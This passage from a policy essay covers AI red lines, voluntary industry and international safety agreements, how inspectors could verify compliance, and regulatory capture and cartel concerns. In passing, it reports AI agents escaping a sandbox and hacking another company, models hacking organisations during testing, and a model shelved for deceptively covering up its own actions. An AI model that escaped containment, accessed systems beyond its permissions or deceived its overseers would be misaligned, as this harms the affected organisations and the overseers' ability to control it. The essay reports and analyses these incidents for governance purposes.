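The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. New capabilities can appear during training, so evidence about an earlier version of a model may not apply to a later one.

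A safety case also needs a definition of "acceptably safe". If the developer chooses the definition, it can write a well-organised argument for a level of risk that the public would reject. The proposal would work best if a public authority set the acceptable level of risk and independent experts looked for flaws in the argument. OpenAI's engineers would still have to write most of the safety case, because they know how the training environment works.

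### A public tracker

Another proposal is a public tracker showing how close each developer's models are to agreed limits. An entry for the water-system example might give the threshold of one simulated plant in ten, a model's latest result of one in twenty, the test date, who ran it and what tools the model had. Anyone could then see that the model was halfway to the threshold and ask whether the safeguards would be ready in time.

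The tracker would have to include unreleased models. OpenAI promises to publish results under its framework for major deployments, which is too late for a limit on development. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July with a High rating for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. A tracker of released models would have shown no Critical model until September, and one updated every six months could have missed the change.

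Scores can also be a poor measure of how close a model is to a limit. Astra scored 100% on one public test of attack skills, and a perfect score can't show how much further a model's abilities extend. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single capability test result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. A tracker should therefore include a safety margin and the date each test was last replaced.

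General measures of progress would be less useful. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Regulators could take a sudden improvement as a sign that a more capable model is coming, but they couldn't tell from it whether that model could attack a water plant.

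Publishing exact results also has risks. Criminals could learn which model is best at attacking infrastructure, and a developer might advertise a high score as proof of its lead. The public version could instead show only broad bands, such as "far from the limit", "notification required" and "limit reached", while regulators receive the full results. An independent tester would have to confirm the band, since a developer close to a limit would have a strong reason to report that it was far away.

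## Can limits hold across rival companies and countries?

A developer that observes a costly limit can lose customers to one that ignores it. Anthropic, for example, no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead. Governments have the same worry about each other. In a New York Times analysis, Sanger (2026) describes the Trump administration's argument that regulation invites China to overtake the United States.

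Competition can defeat a limit, but it doesn't defeat every limit. Much depends on who suffers when somebody crosses it.

### When competition defeats a limit

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to keep to a limit on risky training. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company that crosses the limit alone takes $10 billion of business from its rival. If both cross, neither gains business from the other. Each company that crosses also creates a 5% chance of a disaster, after which governments shut down the industry and both companies lose $100 billion. The table shows one company's expected result.

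| | Rival observes the limit | Rival crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company observes the limit | No change | Loses $15 billion |
| Company crosses the limit | Gains $5 billion | Loses about $10 billion |

The company does better by crossing the red line whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both cross, and each expects to lose about $10 billion that it would have kept if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

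Now suppose the chance of disaster is 15%. A company that crosses the limit alone still wins $10 billion of business, but its expected loss from a disaster is $15 billion. It does better to observe the limit, even if its rival doesn't, so nobody needs to force it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra seems to fit this second case. According to Sanger, the model showed high levels of what OpenAI called deception, covering up its own actions. Such a model is hard to sell and endangers its developer first, so companies have a selfish reason to observe some limits on loss of control. They have much less reason to observe a limit on chatbots that manipulate lonely people into paying for more conversation, because they profit from the harm.

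Companies also have to agree on how great the danger is. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 5% will cross a limit that another company, which puts it at 15%, will respect. Shared test results and incident reports can help a limit hold by bringing these estimates closer together, even if nobody can punish a violation.

They won't be enough when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the disaster in the example, with its 5% chance of happening, also cost the public $1 trillion. A company that crossed the limit alone would gain about $5 billion, while the public could expect to lose $50 billion. To deter the company, the expected penalty must be larger than its $5 billion gain. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than about $10 billion, and if they catch one in ten, more than about $50 billion.

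The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual turnover, or $1.5 billion if turnover is $50 billion. That fine would not deter the company in the example even if inspectors caught every violation, but the EU's power to withdraw a model from the market might.

### When a country can act alone

A government can remove most of the competitive disadvantage of following limits within its own market by applying them to every company that sells there. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers American and Chinese developers as well as European ones. The problem is harder when a country's own developers compete with rivals abroad that follow looser rules.

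Limits that prevent accidents are worth having even if other countries don't adopt them. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, they broke into Hugging Face, another American company. A strict American rule on sandboxes would have protected American businesses whatever China did.

Limits that prevent misuse depend more on what other countries do, since criminals can use foreign models, especially those whose weights anybody can download. An American limit would still slow some criminals, but the benefit shrinks as foreign models catch up.

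Companies and countries also give up very little by observing some limits. The EU banned AI tools for undressing people in pictures without waiting for other countries, and no European company will fall behind in an important technology as a result. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country would gain much by handing that decision to a machine, and both could lose everything. Even so, Sanger notes that the Biden White House needed about 18 months to get Beijing to agree to a single sentence.

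### What companies have signed

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised President Biden that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release, and that they would share information about risks with governments and one another.

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other organisations, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The companies had promised to test their models for dangers before release, but had not agreed on how safe the tests themselves had to be. Many of the hacks happened during testing, so they didn't necessarily break that promise.

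The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to a limit. Sixteen companies signed at first, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

Many signatories published safety frameworks, but each company chose its own thresholds. A company with strict thresholds could therefore lose business to one with lax thresholds, even if both kept their commitments. Anthropic's later change to its pause pledge shows how such a promise can weaken when a company starts to worry about its rivals.

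Developers signed three more agreements in late 2026. The table compares all five.

| Agreement | Forbidden outcome | Numerical limit | Reporting channel | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | None | Companies share information on risks with governments and one another | Outside experts test models before release | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company names its own | None shared | Companies publish frameworks and share further details with governments as appropriate | Outside evaluators, as appropriate | None |
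| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 29 September 2026 | Models must not hack or access systems in unintended ways | None | Auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | None | None | Signatories will strengthen incident alerts, and governments plan channels for whistleblowers | Qualified independent experts | None announced |
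| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | None, beyond a general principle of human control | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

None of the five agreements sets a shared numerical limit for every signatory's models. Only the Seoul commitments include a clear promise to stop, and the 2026 agreements focus on how outsiders or company boards check a developer's work.

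### The American accord and its deadlines

Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure staff fix any problems.

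The outside auditor assesses whether these controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. In the water-system example, a developer might design its filters to stop only half of the attempts to take over a treatment plant. If they did, the auditor could truthfully report that the filters worked as intended, even if a stricter rival's filters stopped 99%.

The accord does not give any company the right to inspect another. Each company hires someone to assess its own work, and the results go to its own board. This is less mutual oversight than Trump suggested when he said of the companies, "They’re really going to be policing each other", or than Elon Musk suggested when he joked, as The Standard reported, that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". Rivals could be good at policing each other, since each would gain from exposing another's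 violation.

Sanger considers the accord stronger than Biden's in one respect. He reports that companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process and give them the power to blow the whistle. But the accord's wording is looser, and a company could apparently comply by hiring an auditor who visits occasionally.

On 3 December the White House's AI task force met the companies and set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the details from Reuters:

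- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have the board committee meet and review its compliance.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one. The dates are still useful because by February 2027 outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, which is much easier to answer than whether it develops AI responsibly. They may not learn what the auditor found, because publishing the findings isn't one of the four layers.

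### The Paris Call and the Dumfries principles

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It covers governments as well as companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists the signatories:

- six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain
- ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia

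The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part without joining the six. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The signatories' plans would give rivals much more information about each other than the American accord would. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, focused on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.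 Developers also promised to set up ways to shut down their models, and governments promised to clarify who is liable when large-scale harm crosses borders.

A common test format could help make a shared limit possible. One developer's model might be able to take over one in ten simulated water plants and another's one in five, but governments can compare these results only if testers used the same simulation and tools for both.

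But the signatories set no shared risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the Call lacks means of enforcement. CeSIA helped organise the campaign for an international agreement on red lines, so it was likely to want more, but its criticism is fair. Macron's office published no timetable or sanctions, and a signatory could release a model that did badly in a shared evaluation without breaking any promise.

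The Dumfries House Principles are broader still. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises policy conferences, led the confidential talks that followed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed the ten principles, which cover topics such as human control, fairness and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

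The limits described in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) were perhaps never meant to hold across rival companies and countries. According to the article, the principles aim to describe human values and limits that people can judge their choices against, without prescribing a regulatory system. That may help a legislature name a protected area, but it does little about competition, since two rivals could both sincerely endorse "prudence at the frontier" and disagree about whether a given model was safe to release.

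OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three agreements from late 2026. Google signed the American accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. Most Chinese developers have signed none of the three. Developers must therefore check which agreements a rival has signed to know what it has promised.

### Are voluntary agreements a useful first step?

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that governments and companies can reach them quickly. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the American accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. The accord took weeks and includes the leading American developers, whose models have caused most of the known incidents.

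In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways because it offers a path to a standard for self-regulation. But he says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A voluntary promise can also have legal effects. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission might act against a developer that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that companies can't simply ignore voluntary codes when calls for regulation are growing. But he asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and said that an audit won't prevent an incident.

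The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happened, companies would already have auditors and internal teams in place, and legislators could see which controls had worked.

The history since 2023 gives reason to doubt that limits will hold. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary commitments of 2023, told Sanger that Biden's team knew they would not be enough. Biden followed them with an executive order, which created the American institute that tests models. Trump cancelled the order after taking office, and three years after the first commitments the White House was collecting similar pledges.

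International promises weakened in a similar way. In *Слабите обещания за AI на срещата в Париж никак не са достатъчни*, a Bloomberg column republished in Bulgarian, Parmy Olson writes that the summits in Britain and Seoul produced concrete commitments from companies to test their systems with government institutes. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, 60 countries signed a vaguer statement about aims such as "trustworthy" AI. The United States and Britain still refused to sign, with Britain saying the statement gave too little practical clarity about global governance.

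So a voluntary agreement doesn't reliably lead to a stricter one. It is more likely to do so if it produces something that a law can make compulsory, such as a common test or a list of auditors. A legislature could use the Paris repository and the American audits in this way, but there seems to be less it could take from the Dumfries principles, other than their aims.

### What scientists and campaigners have asked states to do

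In November 2023, the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, The San Juan Daily Star reported. The declaration warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments have found it much harder to agree on what AI must never do.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists tried to fill that gap in March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing called the International Dialogue on AI Safety. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five red lines:

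- Replication and improvement: AI systems must not copy or upgrade themselves unless people have expressly agreed to it and help them do it.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out by itself an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
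- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce these lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met the shared standard. A government that let its developers ignore the limits might gain a technical lead, but its companies would lose customers abroad.

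The weakness is that nobody has turned words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" into tests that all countries accept. For example, the Critical rating of OpenAI's Astra suggests that, before OpenAI added safeguards, it could do roughly what the fourth red line forbids. But no government had adopted the line or said how to test for it, so nobody had the authority to decide whether Astra had crossed it.

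The scientists met senior Chinese officials on the second day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, whose project hosted the dialogue, reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm, but this didn't commit China to anything.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories include more than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals, and Z.ai signed as a company.

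The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that rival states can agree on. Even competing governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. The sentence on nuclear weapons supports this argument, but it took 18 months, which suggests how slow the process can be. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, which probably made it easier to collect signatures but leaves the most difficult negotiation to governments.

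At the start of December 2026, the deadline was less than a month away and no such agreement was in sight. Neither the Paris Call nor the September declaration includes thresholds or enforcement. The next opportunity may come in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading topic of the discussions.

### The September declaration and the US–China talks

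On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders had endorsed. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders point to recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards of their tests. They make three demands, which Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out:

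- Developers should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds.

The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain and South Africa signed the joint statement, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not. Japan and India didn't sign either, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, and The Standard adds Russia to the list of countries that didn't. France hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later, so its absence doesn't show that it opposes cooperation on AI safety.

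The countries that did not sign are home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, so the signatories can't directly regulate most of the training that worries them. They can still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, which together are large.

The leaders didn't create the institution, say what the thresholds should be, or ask developers to slow down. Stubb would like an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, preferably within the UN. But he told Politico that he was keeping other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He also argued that guardrails would be in the interest of both China and the United States.

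Later that week, Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington. Sanger reports that the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from both countries to start discussing mutual safety steps. Axios also reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. Xi said publicly that AI must always remain under human control, a phrase that Trump tends to leave out. The two governments are unlikely to agree soon on a numerical limit when they can't yet agree on such general wording.

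An incident channel could still be valuable without any shared limit. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the United States. A quick message from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. Both countries would benefit, and neither would have to slow its research.

### What rivals would have to verify

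Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use any model that can take over more than one in ten simulated water plants unless filters stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. Each government would then want proof that the other's developers were complying.

Inspectors would first need to know which models exist, because a developer could declare one model and secretly train another. Registering training runs, as the Beijing scientists proposed, would help if inspectors could check the register against the computer chips in each data centre.

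Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they do 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 96 days. If the operator declares one such run in a year, inspectors can ask what the chips did for the other 269 days, which is long enough for nearly three more runs. The operator might have an innocent explanation, such as running finished models for customers, but it would have to show records.

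This method works best for the largest runs. A developer could split the work among several sites, or find a way to train the same model with far fewer operations. Smaller models for narrow military purposes might never appear in the count. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could fill a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would next have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, because a developer could give them a weaker version. One solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from all the numbers in a model. If the fingerprint of the tested model matches that of the model on the company's servers, the two are almost certainly identical. But developers update their models often, and even a harmless change produces a different fingerprint, so the agreement would have to specify which changes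 require a new test.

American officials would not want to give China a test that simulates in detail how to attack a water plant, and Chinese officials would be just as reluctant to give one to the United States. But if each country used its own secret test, neither could be sure that the other's was hard enough. A neutral institution could hold one test and run it inside each developer's facilities without letting either government copy it. This is one reason to prefer a body like the IAEA, whose inspectors come from countries around the world, to evaluators that each developer chooses.

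Safeguards are harder to verify than capabilities because a company can switch them off after the inspectors leave. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters when its agents broke into Hugging Face. On the same day as the September declaration, a UN scientific panel recommended that developers log what agents do, monitor their behaviour, and build mechanisms to cut them off, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Logs that nobody can alter would let inspectors check later whether the filters had stayed on. But the logs would also contain customers' data and trade secrets, so inspectors might have to work with summaries or small samples.

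AI limits are harder to verify than nuclear ones in one respect: enriched uranium is difficult to produce and hard to move unseen, while somebody can copy a trained model onto a few storage drives. An inspector may be able to confirm that a company deleted a forbidden model from its servers, but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Inspecting large training runs as they happen therefore makes more sense than searching for finished models afterwards.

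Both governments would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. If inspectors needed a year to detect a secret training run, the violator might already have the lead it wanted. Frequent inspections would reduce that lead, and the prospect of losing access to foreign markets or chips would make cheating less attractive.

A first agreement would probably have a better chance if it covered things inspectors can count, such as very large training runs, and left deception and power seeking until there are better tests for them. Such an agreement would miss some dangers. Even such limited inspections are probably years away, because the two governments have so far agreed on little more than talks between experts.

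## Does cooperation let developers write their own rules?

A regulator that relies on developers for facts may also come to share their view of which risks matter, what testers can measure and which safeguards are affordable. In the water-system example, a developer might tell officials that the only risk that matters is a complete takeover of a treatment plant, that nobody can build a more realistic simulation, and that filters can't stop more than 90% of attempts at a reasonable cost. Each claim could be true, but officials who can't check them will probably set the limit the developer would have chosen, even if nobody lied or took a bribe.

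If developers wrote their own rules, that would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a regulator to drop a useless test, or when legislators write a bad law without any help from companies.

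*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. The most advanced AI meets all three.

### Lobbying, staff and information

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the most common answers.

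| Way of influencing policy | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Choosing which information to release or withhold | 9 |
| Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Lobbying is the easiest of these to count. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year. These numbers measure access to officials, but not whether the officials did what the companies wanted.

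Staff can also move between regulators and AI companies. A company that hires an official gains the official's contacts, and officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason not to offend a future employer. Two of the experts brought up Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the French developer Mistral from requirements in the EU AI Act. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) notes that he had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

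The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. Some expected more of them once AI rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules. Governments could make officials wait before taking such jobs, but strict limits would make it harder to recruit people who know how AI companies work.

Control of information matters most for jointly set red lines, because the developer supplies much of the evidence. One former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with a company to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more statistics and can always produce new ones. Officials can lose such a debate even when their original concern was right.

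Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, and the experts were not a random sample.

More recent evidence is mixed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence.

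Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But a count of citations misses private meetings and a developer's biggest advantage, which is unpublished knowledge of its own models.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications.

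The study calls capture an emergency, but it describes how capture works and does not measure how common it is. News articles are also more likely to cover a company that fights a rule than one that quietly helps to improve it. So there is good evidence that AI companies try to influence policy in many ways, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed at the public's expense.

### Why cooperation and capture go together

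In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also make capture easier. They start from a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory can comply with the aims of a pollution law or evade them, and the agency can be flexible or strict. The table shows how much pollution the factory removes in a year and what it pays.

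| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

A flexible agency overlooks technical violations if a firm finds a cheaper way to cut pollution, while a strict one insists on the equipment the law requires, even if the firm has already cut its pollution another way.

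If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, then whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets 25 more tons removed by being strict. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between rival developers.

Repeated dealings can remove a firm's incentive to evade a flexible agency. Suppose the agency starts out flexible, then stays flexible after any year in which the firm complies and is strict after any year in which it evades. A firm that evades for one year saves $1 million. If it complies again the next year, it faces a strict agency and pays $4 million instead of $2 million. With these numbers, and ignoring interest, evasion doesn't pay if the chance that the two will deal with each other again is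 more than one half.

An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, co-written by Braithwaite, found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. These conditions let both sides build trust, but also exchange favours. Most of them would apply to an AI regulator, which would deal repeatedly with a handful of large developers and would probably have to recruit some of its testers from them.

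A captured agency stays flexible even when the firm evades, so the firm removes only 50 tons of pollution, less than the 75 it would remove if the two sides fought each other. Cooperation is therefore better for the public than conflict only if the regulator is willing to punish evasion.

An agency may stop punishing evasion even if it has only a little sympathy for the firm. Suppose each side scores the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the agency gives some weight to the firm's score as well as its own. If the firm evades, a strict response gives both sides a 2, while a flexible response gives the agency a 1 and the firm a 4. The agency therefore prefers to be flexible once it gives the firm's score more than a third of the weight.

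Some sympathy is useful, however, because an agency that considers a firm's costs won't demand pointless equipment once the firm has cut its pollution. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and think it benefits society. But with the scores above, the agency stops making pointless demands at the same weight at which it stops punishing evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that training and professional norms can separate the two, so that regulators disapprove of colleagues who ignore cheating as well as those who are needlessly strict. For example, an AI regulator could accept a better test than the one in its rules but refuse one that is merely easier to pass.

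### A seat for public-interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite's main remedy, which they call tripartism, is to add a third party. A public-interest group would see all the information the regulator sees, join negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

The group can be a charity or a trade association. They suggest, for example, that an association of car rental firms could defend the public's interest in reliable cars. An association of water companies might defend limits on AI that can attack treatment plants, since its members understand the plants and would suffer from an attack. A children's charity would be well suited to defending limits on chatbots that manipulate minors.

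More participants make capture more expensive, and some activists can't be won over at any price. Suppose a developer would gain $3 million from a lenient decision and could win over the regulator by spending $1 million on lobbying. If it also had to win over three independent groups for $1 million each, the total cost would be $4 million, more than the decision is worth to it.

But some groups attract members and donations by fighting companies, and might reject a sensible agreement for that reason. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups are more likely to do this when governments shut them out, because excluded groups can't tell an honest company from a dishonest one and so have reason to attack both.

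There is little evidence for this. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical, and they discuss contrary evidence from Scholz, who found that workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups influence regulation, and that their remedies are therefore unlikely to help the public.

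AI adds the problem of secrecy, because a group with full access would see unpatched security flaws and details of how a model attacks infrastructure. Governments could give security clearance to a few representatives. But Ayres and Braithwaite rely on rival groups and candidates to replace anyone who becomes too friendly with a company, and requiring clearance would leave fewer people able to step in. Groups would also need money to hire their own technical experts, or they would depend on the developer's explanations as much as the regulator does.

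The simplest version of tripartism, in which a single public interest group takes part, is meant for enforcing existing laws. Ayres and Braithwaite consider it too narrow for writing new rules, which includes drawing red lines. More people should have a say in how much risk is tolerable, because everybody bears the risk.

Public comments are a poor way to find out what citizens will tolerate. Tran and colleagues excluded more than 10,000 short comments from their analysis, about 80% of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Among the longer comments, those from individuals cited the fewest sources. Citations help support a claim that a filter works, but people don't need them to say that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass poisoning is too high. A regulator could ask a representative group of citizens whether they would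 accept that risk, explain the trade-offs of a stricter limit, and publish their answer before negotiating with developers.

### Is cooperation among developers a cartel?

Smaller companies also worry that the largest developers will write rules that suit themselves. On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Two days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a FINRA-style body.

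Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails. He thought the dispute was about who would write the rules, who could take part, and whose interests the rules would serve. Cohere competes with the companies he accused, and Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework the lowest score of the twelve they graded. Those are reasons to be wary of his motives, but he still raises a good question.

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or holding back products. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. AI Central's commentary *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that developers cooperate on safety in the same areas in which they compete. A company that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release also influences when its rivals can release theirs.

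Suppose three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months. The delay might prevent a disaster, but it would also spare each company the expense of racing the others, while customers waited longer for better products. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the companies had agreed to the delay for safety or for their own benefit. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Sam Altman defended coordination by saying that companies need "enough time to do this safely".

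Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to *Big AI*, an OpEdNews opinion piece hostile to the companies. The subscribers allege that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development.

American antitrust law gives companies little guidance on when they may collaborate with competitors. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on the subject. It asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when AI Central wrote its commentary. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards.

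*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July for a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Much of the cooperation that safety requires does not seem to need a broad antitrust exemption. OpenAI can tell Anthropic how its agents escaped a sandbox without the two companies agreeing on prices or release dates. Agreements about when to train or release models are much more likely to restrict competition. It would be better for a public authority to order a pause in training or releases, because companies that obey the same legal limit are not conspiring with one another. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to give regulators a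 larger role in setting limits.

A lasting cartel may also be hard to form. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points to the fierce rivalry between technology executives and to Mark Zuckerberg's lack of interest in joining one. If Meta and the Chinese developers stayed out, they could take customers from companies that held back their products.

Strict rules could still protect large companies, even without a secret agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. Lawmakers have partly addressed this by exempting smaller developers from some requirements, such as the compulsory audits in Illinois.

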